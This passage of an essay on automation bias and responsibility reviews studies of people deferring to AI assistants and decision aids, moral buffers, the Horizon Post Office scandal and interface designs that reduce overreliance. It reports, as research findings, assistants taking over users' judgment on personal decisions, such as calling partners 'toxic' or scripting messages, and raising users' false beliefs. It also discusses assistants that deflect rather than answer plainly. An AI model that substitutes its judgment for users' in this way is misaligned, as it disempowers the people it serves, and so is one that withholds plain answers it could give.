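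These users reached the conclusion themselves and wanted an authority to endorse it, whereas in the Patriot case the conclusion came from the computer. Making an interface less authoritative, as Cummings advised, would help less when the user's own judgment is the problem. It might make the assistant's endorsement matter less, but an assistant that nobody respects would also have difficulty persuading the user to abandon the theory.

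Deference itself was more visible when people asked Claude to decide things for them. They asked who was right in an argument, whether a partner was manipulative, and exactly what to write to someone they were dating, then returned for the next instruction. Anthropic stresses that these users gave up their judgment voluntarily and that Claude did what they asked without pressuring them.

Sharma and colleagues consider deference harmful only when it leaves a person with false beliefs, values that are not her own, or actions she would not endorse. Children rightly defer to their parents, patients treat doctors as authorities, and some adults choose relationships in which they cede authority to someone else. Their view agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which a user who is less accurate than her aid often does best by following it. For example, a person who calls Claude the expert on tax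 forms and fills his in correctly has projected authority onto it without being harmed.

The calculation is harder to apply to the subjects where the study found the most risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software. People can test whether code runs, but they can't score advice about whom to love in the same way. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and whom to love seems to be one of them. Claude also usually gets only one side of a quarrel, so it would be a poor judge even if the question had a correct answer.

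### Moral dilemmas and the effect of giving reasons

If people treated an assistant as a moral authority, its verdict should sway them even without reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested this with 165 people in Russia, using dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one life to save several. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, participants heard answers chosen to contradict what most people would consider right.

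One group heard these answers from six actors who posed as fellow participants on a video call. A second group heard them in a synthetic voice that supposedly belonged to an AI. A third heard them in the same kind of voice, with a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. A control group answered alone.

The AI's answers had more influence when they came with reasons, by 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual standards of psychology. The AI that gave reasons had about as much influence as the human majority, although groups of around 40 people are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

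Interviews suggest why answers without reasons had so little effect. People who heard these answers described the AI as a "soulless machine" or said it needed more training. One asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." Those who heard reasons were more respectful, and some said the AI had made the problem clearer.

This pattern looks more like persuasion than authority in Arendt's sense, because people defer to an authority without waiting for its arguments. Jones and colleagues' comparison of conversations with bare messages also suggested persuasion. However, giving reasons can also make a speaker seem more expert. One participant who had heard the AI's justifications agreed that it knew more about morality than he did, saying that the "fundamental postulates" were built into it. He may have deferred to the AI because it sounded like a philosopher, without weighing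 what it said.

To separate these possibilities, the researchers would have needed a group that read the same justifications on a card that named no source. If the card had influenced participants as much as the AI did, the arguments would have explained the effect. The researchers would also have needed a human majority that gave reasons, because the actors gave only answers.

The human majority influenced people differently. In that group, 56% of the answers people gave aloud differed from those they wrote down privately at the same time, compared with 3% or less in the AI groups. Venerina and colleagues suggest that AI reasoning may therefore change people's moral views more deeply than social pressure does. That goes beyond their evidence, because they did not test anyone later and because people have less reason to hide disagreement with a machine than with other people.

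The result calls for some caution because the paper's description of its measure conflicts with its interpretation. The researchers scored how far each person's answers fell from a set of "predicted" answers, and treated a small distance as a sign of conformity. But they say the predicted answers came from the control group, which had heard no one else's opinion. If so, a small distance would mean that people had kept to their own views, and the result would be reversed. The interviews support the researchers' interpretation, so the description is probably wrong, but another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

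### When several AIs agree

A user who doubts one assistant can ask another. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied how people respond to advice from one, three or five AIs. Its 348 participants in Japan made 50 yes-or-no predictions about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They answered, read each AI's prediction with a short explanation, and answered again. Every AI was right in 70% of cases, and participants were right in about 64% before seeing any advice.

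Three AIs helped people more than one AI did on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, final accuracy was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. Five AIs were not reliably better than one on any task.

Agreement among the AIs had a much larger effect than their number. When participants in the income task disagreed with a panel of three, they switched to its answer 84% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 44% if one AI dissented. The other two tasks showed the same pattern at lower rates. In panels of five, a single dissenter also reduced switching on the questions about reoffending and dating.

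Unanimity is often a good reason to change one's mind. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be right in about 93% of the cases where they all agree. But Tsuchiya and Baba's AIs were trained on the same 500 examples, so they probably shared many mistakes. In the income task, participants who initially disagreed with a unanimous panel usually switched to its answer, but their final answers were right only 57% of the time. When their first answer was right and the unanimous panel was wrong, they kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when the panel included a dissenter.

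Some participants said they simply counted votes, while others felt they had to go along with the majority. The switching rates do not distinguish between these two reasons. Either way, several AIs that agree can have an authority that none of them has alone, and that authority may be undeserved if they learned from similar data. Someone who asks a second chatbot for another opinion could run into the same problem.

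Giving the AIs human faces, names and a chatty style did not detectably change how often people followed their recommendations, which fits the earlier findings on robots' appearance.

### Developers' rules

How readily an assistant acts as an authority depends partly on its training. Developers have long trained models on people's ratings of their answers, which may reward them for acting as authorities. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with at least a moderate risk of distortion had higher approval than average. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but it was high when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

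The researchers then tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer and so helps steer training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over someone's judgment and had the model choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. Its choices barely changed the share of answers that took over the person's judgment. Standard training may not encourage assistants to do this, but it does not reliably discourage them either.

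Developers also train models on data generated from written rules, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the titles of rules in a version from early 2025, including "Express uncertainty", "Avoid overstepping" and "Don't be sycophantic". The first two would restrain an assistant that sounds too sure or takes over too much, and the third would sometimes require it to contradict the user.

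Sharma and colleagues' guide for rating conversations makes a similar distinction in more detail. It is a research tool, not company policy, but it shows what some of Anthropic's researchers consider good behaviour. The guide gives its best rating to an assistant that corrects mistakes, cites evidence and admits uncertainty on factual questions, and that offers several perspectives on questions of value and helps users work out what they care about. If someone is unsure about a job offer, for instance, the assistant should ask what matters most to them in a job.

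### Declining the role or speaking plainly

The case for an assistant that declines the role of authority is strongest for personal decisions. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their own values, so an assistant that substitutes its judgment for theirs can disempower them even when the advice is meant to help. A popular assistant also advises far more people than a friend could, so a habit of calling partners "toxic" could affect a great many relationships. Users are unlikely to correct the habit because they tend to approve of these conversations at the time.

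An assistant that too readily declines to give a judgment can also fail people. A user who thinks his neighbours are spying on him needs to hear that the evidence is poor, not that "only you can decide what feels true". The same goes for a cancer patient who plans to replace chemotherapy with vitamin C. Sharma and colleagues themselves put immediate safety ahead of empowerment for people in an acute crisis.

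Constant deflection can also be patronising. An adult who asks whether her email sounds rude probably wants an answer. A show of modesty may change little. The model the researchers used to grade answers sometimes rated otherwise identical advice differently when the assistant added something like "but you know best". An assistant could learn to add the phrase while still making people's decisions for them.

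The two cases conflict less than they appear to, because an assistant can refuse the title of "Master" and still say plainly that vitamin C does not cure cancer. Questions that mix fact and value, such as "Is he manipulating me?", are harder. To answer honestly, the assistant would usually have to admit that it can't tell from one side of the story. It could describe what manipulation looks like and mention other explanations for his behaviour, but let the user decide.

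Plain speaking works only if the assistant's confidence matches its accuracy. If the assistant is equally confident when right and when wrong, plain speaking will give its mistakes the same authority as its correct answers. The case for an assistant that holds back is then stronger, at least on questions where users can't check the answers.

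## Responsibility and the organisation behind the machine

Some Claude users who regretted sending a message the assistant had drafted wrote "it wasn't me". They may have meant that they were not to blame, or they may have been accepting blame for not writing the message themselves. The fourth premise of Cummings's argument, that felt responsibility shifts from people to the machine when they accept its recommendations, predicts the first meaning.

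### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Suppose a nurse gives a patient a harmful dose of a drug because a hospital program recommended it. She may feel responsible, her colleagues may judge her responsible, and she may actually be responsible. Any of these can be true without the others. She may feel guilty for months about an error that nobody could have spotted, or the hospital may dismiss her for giving the dose even though she is sure she did nothing wrong.

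The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal, role and liability responsibility. The nurse is causally responsible if her action led to the harm. Her role responsibility comes with the duties of her job, and she has liability responsibility if she broke the law in causing the harm. The program can share the causal responsibility, but it has no professional duties and no court can punish it.

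*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) explains that philosophers typically hold a person morally responsible for a harm only if she contributed to it and understood enough about the situation. A machine can therefore make someone actually less responsible, by hiding information from her or leaving her no real choice, and she is then right to feel less responsible. Cummings was worried about people who feel less responsible than they are, which a drop in felt responsibility does not by itself show.

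### The moral buffer and related ideas

The moral buffer that Cummings described can be an object, such as a weapons display, or a process, such as an automated recommendation. Much of her case concerned physical distance. She cited the military historian Dave Grossman, who reported that soldiers fighting hand to hand often refuse to kill, while those firing from far away almost never refuse. Grossman also thought that video screens and thermal sights create emotional distance, which he called "Nintendo warfare".

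This sort of distance has little to do with authority. A missile operator may be untroubled by deaths a thousand miles away even if he chose the target himself and thinks the computer is useless. But Cummings also believed that people can come to see the computer as having made the decision, and Premise 4 concerns only this second kind of buffer.

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people silence their consciences to do something they would normally condemn. For example, they may give a killing a milder name or tell themselves that a superior is to blame. Disengagement happens in a person's mind. Buffers are the screens or procedures that make it easier, and Cummings called them "conduits" for disengagement. A buffer can also affect someone with nothing to excuse, such as a mission planner who has never pictured the people at the target.

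Milgram's agentic state, in which people see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes, requires somebody to give the orders. Cummings, however, was writing about commanders and doctors who have the authority to decide and whose software only advises them.

People in a group can also feel less responsible for a task because others share it. Cummings suggested that a computer might become one more member of the group, and that designers should involve as few people as possible in a decision. She drew on research into social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka's report to NASA describes an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen when working in threes as when working alone.

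Skitka tested this on her flight simulator with 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. The pairs did not make detectably more or fewer omission or commission errors than the students who flew alone. If both members of a pair had watched as carefully as a person alone, they should have caught more of the monitor's mistakes, so each may have been relying on the other. But the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, which left them less time to watch. The experiment gives little support to Cummings's advice to keep groups small, and it did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

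Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes almost the reverse of a moral buffer. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. American headlines focused on the pilots. But Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft. The controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The stall warning went silent when the stall became extreme, and came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

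Operators aren't always blamed for accidents. Newspapers attributed the Therac-25 radiation overdoses to a computer mistake. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not see that the machine had malfunctioned.

An operator can experience both a moral buffer and a moral crumple zone, because the first affects what the operator feels and the second affects how others judge them. For example, a pilot may feel that the autopilot was in charge while the public holds him responsible for everything it did.

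### A score that settles when life support ends

Cummings's main example of a computer taking on a moral burden was APACHE, the program that estimates a patient's chances of survival. According to Cummings, people generally regarded it as good at predicting outcomes for groups of patients but not for individuals, and its designers recommended using it only for consultation.

She then imagined overworked staff relying more on the program because it had been accurate so often, and coming to see it as a legitimate authority on when to stop treatment. Its output could become a rule of thumb and then the default. A doctor could then tell herself that the computer, not she, had decided to turn off life support.

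Everything after Cummings's description of the program is hypothetical. She wrote about what "could" happen and invented the doctor's excuse. She did not name any hospital where the score had become the default or any doctor who felt relieved of the decision.

The example also leaves out the step that turns APACHE's estimate of a probability into a recommendation. If 87.5% of similar patients die, one in eight survives. Whether to continue treatment depends on what this patient would have wanted, how much she is suffering and perhaps who else needs the bed. For the score to settle the question, somebody has to choose a cutoff, such as ending treatment when the risk of death is above 95%. If the hospital's managers choose it, they have taken over part of the decision. A doctor who then says that the computer decided is right that she did not decide alone, but she shared the decision with the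 managers, not the computer.

A doctor who mentions the score, telling a family that seven in eight patients like their mother die, may just be giving them her main reason rather than avoiding responsibility. Cummings accepted that people in medicine need some emotional distance to do their jobs.

### Blame for the computer

Cummings relied on *It's the Computer's Fault* (Friedman and Millett, 1995) for evidence that people hold computers responsible. *It's the Computer's Fault* describes interviews with 29 computer science students about two imaginary errors. In one, a computer gave a cancer patient too much radiation, and in the other, it rejected a qualified job applicant. The researchers asked about versions in which the computer ran by itself, someone with little status or expertise (such as a hospital orderly) operated it, or an expert (such as the attending physician) oversaw it.

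On average, 21% of the students, or about six people, consistently blamed the computer. The proportion did not differ significantly between versions.

The students' reasons suggest that even these few were not shifting much moral responsibility to the computer. When they blamed the computer, 96% of their justifications referred to its part in the events that led to the harm, whereas 80% of their justifications for blaming people referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. Most of those who blamed the computer therefore seem to have meant that it caused the harm, as it did in these stories.

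Blaming a computer doesn't necessarily mean blaming people less, because both can be fully to blame. One finding fits Cummings's concern better. When students excused a person, 41% of their justifications were that the person had deferred to an authority, perhaps out of habit or because the authority had more power or knowledge. However, Friedman and Millett do not say whether the authority was ever the computer.

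### Acting under orders

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has measured how responsible people feel when they hurt someone because they were told to. *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, Lawfare's review of her 2024 book, describes her method, which uses real electric shocks and no deception. Two strangers sit at a table, and one can press a button to give the other a painful shock. In one condition, the person with the button decides freely in each of 60 rounds and earns five pence for every shock. In the other, an experimenter stands by the table and orders that person to give a shock or not, usually for a total of 30 shocks. The participants swap roles halfway through.

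Participants also estimate the delay between pressing the button and hearing a tone. People tend to perceive a shorter delay after a movement they chose than after a passive one, so Caspar uses the estimate as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who acts. Participants perceived longer delays when following orders than when choosing freely, and in questionnaires they said they felt less responsible for what they had been ordered to do.

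The two measures together make it less likely that participants were just making excuses, since few would know which delay estimate made them look innocent. But the delays also seemed longer when participants were ordered not to give a shock, so the measure seems to reflect being told what to do more than feeling less guilty about harm. Caspar did not ask how responsible participants considered the experimenter. They may have shifted responsibility to the experimenter, as Milgram would have predicted, or felt less responsible without shifting it to anyone.

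These experiments are only indirect evidence about decision support, because orders leave people less freedom than recommendations do. Participants may therefore have been partly right to feel less responsible.

### Overseeing a drone

Faas and colleagues tested a situation closer to the one that worried Cummings. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI greyed out those it classified as unsafe. Depending on the group, this left participants with six, four, two or one to choose from. They had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever participants did, and they then rated how responsible they were.

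People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with four or six. This is evidence against a broad version of premise 4, because an AI that removes four of six options has steered the decision considerably, yet felt responsibility did not detectably fall. It fell only when people could do nothing except approve the AI's choice or let the time pass without acting, which could not have saved the drone. These participants had almost no control, so it was reasonable for them to feel less responsible.

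Every action in the last emergency led to a crash, so participants with six options were no more able to prevent it than those with one. Yet those who had a choice mistakenly felt responsible, presumably because they thought a different choice would have worked.

It is unclear whether people who felt less responsible held the machine more responsible instead. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that judgments of the AI's responsibility did not change, but in their results they report a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six. They also conclude that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, because participants gave it some of the responsibility. Like Friedman and Millett's students, participants may only have meant that the AI helped to cause the crash.

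The experiment varied how much control people had, not how authoritative the AI seemed. It is therefore better evidence that people feel less responsible when they have no choice than that an authoritative AI makes them feel less responsible.

### Having to answer for a decision

In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the reverse of premise 4, whether accountability reduces errors. Participants who had to justify themselves made fewer errors and, according to Cummings, performed better overall. The benefit appeared when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

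In a later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

In *Automation Bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did make fewer errors, which fits Cummings's view that a sense of responsibility protects against automation bias. But the researchers found this pattern only in an analysis they carried out afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Imposed accountability may also add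 little for professionals who already expect to answer for their mistakes.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, defines accountability as readiness to explain one's actions to others, and responsibility as an obligation. He noted that participants in earlier experiments might have been responding to the experimenter, who was present as an authority figure. In his experiment, 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure supervising. Wilkins told half that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups shared different amounts of resources with their partner, but did not differ detectably in how prepared they said they were to justify their decisions.

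That result complicates tests of premise 4, because expecting to explain themselves may change how people behave without changing how accountable they say they feel. The participants' answers may also have been a poor measure, since someone can feel accountable and still be badly prepared for an interview.

### Reasons for overriding and none for accepting

The effect of accountability depends on what people expect to answer for. Skitka's participants had to answer for their performance, and checking the instruments was the best way to do well. But an employee may have to answer mainly for following procedure, in which case accepting the computer's advice is the safer choice.

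The psychologist Philip Tetlock described a similar problem in a 1985 paper that Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises. If people know what their superiors think, the easiest response is to adopt the same view, which Tetlock called the acceptability heuristic. People think more carefully when they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. Staff usually have a good idea what their managers think of an expensive new system, so they may adopt that view too.

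People may defer to a system because of their organisation's rules, even if they do not consider the system an authority. If an organisation requires reasons for overriding a system but none for accepting its recommendation, a user may comply because overriding is more trouble or riskier for her career. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, identifies organisations as one of three sources of automation bias, along with users and technical design.

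New Jersey has a rule of this kind for judges. Under its bail reform law, in force since 2017, judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial receive a recommendation based on a risk assessment. A judge whose release order goes against the recommendation must explain why in the order, but the provision does not require an explanation from a judge who follows the recommendation.

Requiring judges to explain in writing why they depart from a recommendation may discourage them from doing so out of prejudice, and it gives others something to review. But the requirement also makes it hard to tell why a judge accepted a recommendation. She may think the assessment predicts better than she can, or she may have reached the same conclusion herself. She may also want to avoid the paperwork, or the headlines if she releases someone against advice and he commits a crime.

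Users can have a strong incentive to accept recommendations they believe are wrong. Suppose a user must write an explanation whenever she overrides the system, which counts as a penalty of 1. If the override turns out badly, the blame adds a penalty of 10. Following bad advice carries a penalty of only 2, because she can say that she followed the system. If she thinks a recommendation is 70% likely to be wrong, her expected penalty is 4 for overriding it (1 + 0.3 × 10) and 1.4 for accepting it (0.7 × 2). If she considers only her own interests, she will accept it, and she will override only when she is at least 92% sure that the system is wrong.

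Reducing the system's perceived authority would make no difference to this user, who already thinks poorly of its advice. She may not feel less responsible, and may feel worse for having followed a recommendation she did not believe.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office's Horizon system is the most damaging British example of an organisation backing its computer against the people who used it. Horizon was accounting software from the Fujitsu-owned company ICL, and the Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. It recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office generally demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch.

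Software faults created some of these shortfalls, but subpostmasters had no access to the technical records that might have proved it. From 2005, when the accounts showed a shortfall at the end of a trading period, Horizon let them pay in the money or settle it centrally, which created a debt to the Post Office. The screen had no option to dispute the figure, so subpostmasters who disagreed had to ring a helpline. They could not leave the accounts open and continue trading.

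Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000 and watched it double as she followed the instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge. Seema Misra, who argued at trial that Horizon might be at fault, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected to Horizon, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions. Many others avoided prosecution but used their savings, or borrowed, to repay money they had never taken.

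Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led 555 claimants in a civil case against the Post Office. In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in May 2024. In July 2025, Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

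Subpostmasters repeatedly questioned Horizon. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, made 91 calls to the helpline. They paid the shortfalls it reported mainly because the Post Office could end their contracts, sue them or prosecute them. This authority belonged to the Post Office, and making the interface look less authoritative would not have reduced it.

Post Office staff are harder to judge. Many investigators probably believed Horizon's figures, and the system's perceived authority may explain much of what they did. But the organisation also had money and a reputation to protect. In 2013, the barrister Simon Clarke warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office was still defending Horizon in court six years later. By then, some of those involved had good reason to doubt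 the system, so faith in the computer can't fully explain their actions.

The case also fits poorly with premise 4. Some subpostmasters came to believe they must have made a mistake, especially when the Post Office told them nobody else was having trouble. When they accepted Horizon's output, they felt more responsible, because the output was in effect an accusation. They were in an extreme version of Elish's moral crumple zone, taking the blame for losses that often existed only in the software.

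### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. For most of the 1980s and 1990s, anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal court first had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this impractical, and Parliament abolished the requirement with effect from April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Criminal courts then relied on an older common-law presumption that mechanical instruments work properly, which judges also apply to computers.

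The presumption works much like New Jersey's rule for judges, because whoever doubts the machine must give reasons. The prosecution had to prove that Horizon had been working only if the defendant could point to evidence of a fault. But Fujitsu held the technical records, and the Post Office often failed to disclose what it knew about errors, so a subpostmaster who was right that the figure was wrong could still have no evidence to show a court.

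The presumption was only one cause of the convictions. In 2021, the Court of Appeal based its decision on the Post Office's failures to investigate and to disclose evidence. Many defendants had also pleaded guilty, so no court tested the figures in their cases. But the presumption means a court can accept a computer's output because of a legal rule, whatever the judge thinks of computers.

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. The presumption was still law when the consultation closed that April. Simply restoring the old requirement would create its own difficulties, because prosecutors now use computer evidence in many cases, including text messages and breathalyser readings that nobody disputes.

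### Telling perceived authority from self-protection

If an organisation makes it easy to agree with a system and risky to disagree, employees who trust the system and those who are protecting themselves will both follow it, but the two groups should behave differently once the rules change. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning some doctors to give a reason only when they override a diagnostic program, and others to give one whether they override it or accept its advice. Having to explain every decision should lead to more overrides if doctors were mostly protecting themselves, and should have less effect if they were deferring to the program's judgment.

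This test would not be enough by itself. Having to explain why they accepted advice might make doctors think harder about it and reject more of it, even if they had previously accepted it out of deference. Requiring reasons only for overrides could also suggest to doctors that the hospital has found the program reliable. The rule would then increase the program's perceived authority as well as making disagreement more work.

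The hospital would therefore also need to know what the doctors privately believed. Doctors could record their diagnoses before and after seeing the advice, with a guarantee that their managers would never see them. A doctor whose private diagnosis changed to match the program's would have come to believe it, while one who followed the program but privately kept her first diagnosis would probably be protecting herself. In the experiment on moral dilemmas described earlier, public and private answers often differed when people faced a human majority but hardly ever when they faced an AI. However, no employer was backing that AI, so the gap between public and private answers might be much larger at work.

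Knowing what doctors privately believed would still not show whether they had deferred or been persuaded, so some recommendations should come without a supporting argument. Some should also be wrong, to show whether doctors were accepting too many.

Testing Premise 4 requires a further measurement. Researchers could give two groups of doctors the same advice and the same freedom to reject it, and vary only how authoritative the program appears. After a simulated patient is harmed, they could ask each doctor who was responsible, once in confidence and once in a statement to a review panel. A doctor who was protecting herself might blame the program when speaking to the panel but blame herself in confidence. If Cummings is right, doctors who followed the more authoritative program should feel less responsible even in confidence.

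## How to design systems that can cause harm

Cummings wanted designers to limit how far users see an interface as a legitimate authority. Most measures that researchers have tried instead directly target excessive acceptance, the third premise of her argument. They change what the screen shows or make users think before accepting a recommendation, so users can catch the machine's mistakes without respecting it any less.

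### Showing the situation instead of an action

A command display shows the user which action to take. With a status display, which shows what is happening, she has to choose the action herself, and this gives her a chance to notice that something is wrong.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared a display that showed pilots where ice had formed on the aircraft with one that told them what to do about it. Ice on either the wings or the tail can cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the stall worse. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a simulator, 16 of them with ice. Nine pilots had the first display, nine had the second, and nine had neither. The displays were right 70% of the time.

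Both displays helped pilots when the displays were right, but when the displays were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid. The harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) report in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* that pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. If those rates held across all the approaches, pilots with an aid that was right 70% of the time would have stalled about 39% of the time (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), more often than pilots without one. The aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time to break even. The rates are not separated by display, so the break-even point for each of the two displays is unknown.

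Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields, including medicine, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That condition is too strict, because a command display that was wrong once in ten thousand uses could save far more people than it harmed. But their results are a good reason to avoid commands from an aid that is often wrong.

Users of a status display need the time and knowledge to work out a response themselves. The display can also present a judgment as if it were a fact, as the missile symbol on the Patriot crew's radar did. That symbol would have helped the crew only if it had also shown how weak the evidence was.

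### Having the user decide first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the user think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. In software, the usual version hides the machine's answer until the user has entered her own. She then has an assessment to defend, and will notice if she gives it up to defer to the machine.

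In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three forcing functions, which are designs meant to make people think before accepting a machine's advice. One asked people to make their own decision before seeing the advice, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only on request. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that forcing functions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in one-off decisions. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

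The benefit does not always appear. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations. They failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may well need the most help. Participants in Holbrook's drone experiments also had to answer before the robot gave its opinion, and they still changed their answers most of the time when it disagreed.

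One likely reason is that deciding first reveals a disagreement without showing who is right. In the earlier calculation, the aid was more accurate than the user, and she was right in only 31% of the cases where they disagreed. If writing down her answer had made her more attached to it, she would have rejected more good advice. Deciding first should therefore work best when users have information that the machine lacks, as when a doctor can see the patient.

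A forcing step also takes time. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day and spends 20 extra seconds on each loses more than half an hour. Cummings accepted this kind of delay, arguing that a heavier workload can keep operators engaged and that a decision aid should put the quality of decisions ahead of their speed. That is reasonable for a few dangerous decisions a day, but people who face a forcing step hundreds of times will probably learn to type anything that gets them past it.

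### Questions and reasons

Other measures prompt users to question the advice after they receive it. Pim Haselager, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and his colleagues proposed "reflection machines", programs that ask a user about her reasoning instead of offering another answer. Such a program might ask a doctor which symptom her diagnosis fails to explain. In 2022 they described a prototype for medical and legal decisions, which showed that such a program was feasible but did not show that it improved decisions.

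There is some evidence that a simpler prompt can help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that people relied less on bad suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong. But if an aid is right 95% of the time, a prompt that appears with every recommendation will cast doubt on 19 good recommendations for each bad one. Showing the prompt only in doubtful cases avoids this, but the program must be able to identify those cases.

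A system can give reasons for its advice so that people are persuaded instead of simply deferring, but people also find reasons for wrong answers persuasive. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on both its correct and its incorrect answers. Overreliance was lower when the model cited sources and when its wrong explanations were visibly inconsistent.

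The effort of checking may explain why some explanations reduce overreliance and others don't. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem alone. For a drug dose, a line of arithmetic showing the patient's weight takes a second to check, while a paragraph of fluent reasoning takes longer to check than the dose itself.

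### General warnings

Designers often add a disclaimer because it takes almost no effort. It might make users see the software as less authoritative, or just remind them to ask someone else.

In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore and colleagues (2021) had 32 people ask simulated voice assistants medical questions. Each person heard four answers, all of which could have caused harm. One assistant suggested aspirin and similar painkillers to someone taking a blood thinner. Half of the answers ended with a warning that the information was no substitute for a doctor's advice. Participants then said what they would do.

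Participants planned to contact a doctor or other health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with the disclaimer and 4 of the 64 without it. This large difference does not show that the disclaimer made people reject the advice, because the extra people who chose to ask a professional might otherwise have chosen to look for more information or do nothing. Bickmore and colleagues report that people planned to follow the harmful advice in 54 of the 128 cases, but not how many of these came with a disclaimer.

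The assistants also repeated each question before answering it, either accurately or garbled. People planned to follow the harmful advice in 33 of 64 cases after an accurate repetition and 21 of 64 after a garbled one. The published statistics for this comparison are inconsistent, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is plausible. Someone who hears her question repeated correctly learns that the assistant heard it, and may conclude that its answer is also correct.

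Several people interviewed thought the disclaimer made the assistant seem more professional, and one said that "real companies always have a disclaimer". For them, the warning had unintentionally become an authority cue. Others dismissed it as legal self-protection or expected to start ignoring it if they heard it every time.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) makes the stronger claim, in its subtitle, that disclaimers create overconfidence. Its 52 respondents, most of them young and technically literate, rated their own trust, and the study did not check whether they had read the disclaimer. This evidence is too weak to establish that disclaimers backfire, but combined with Metzger's chatbot experiment, in which disclaimers failed to lower trust, it is a reason not to rely on them.

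### Stating limits and confidence

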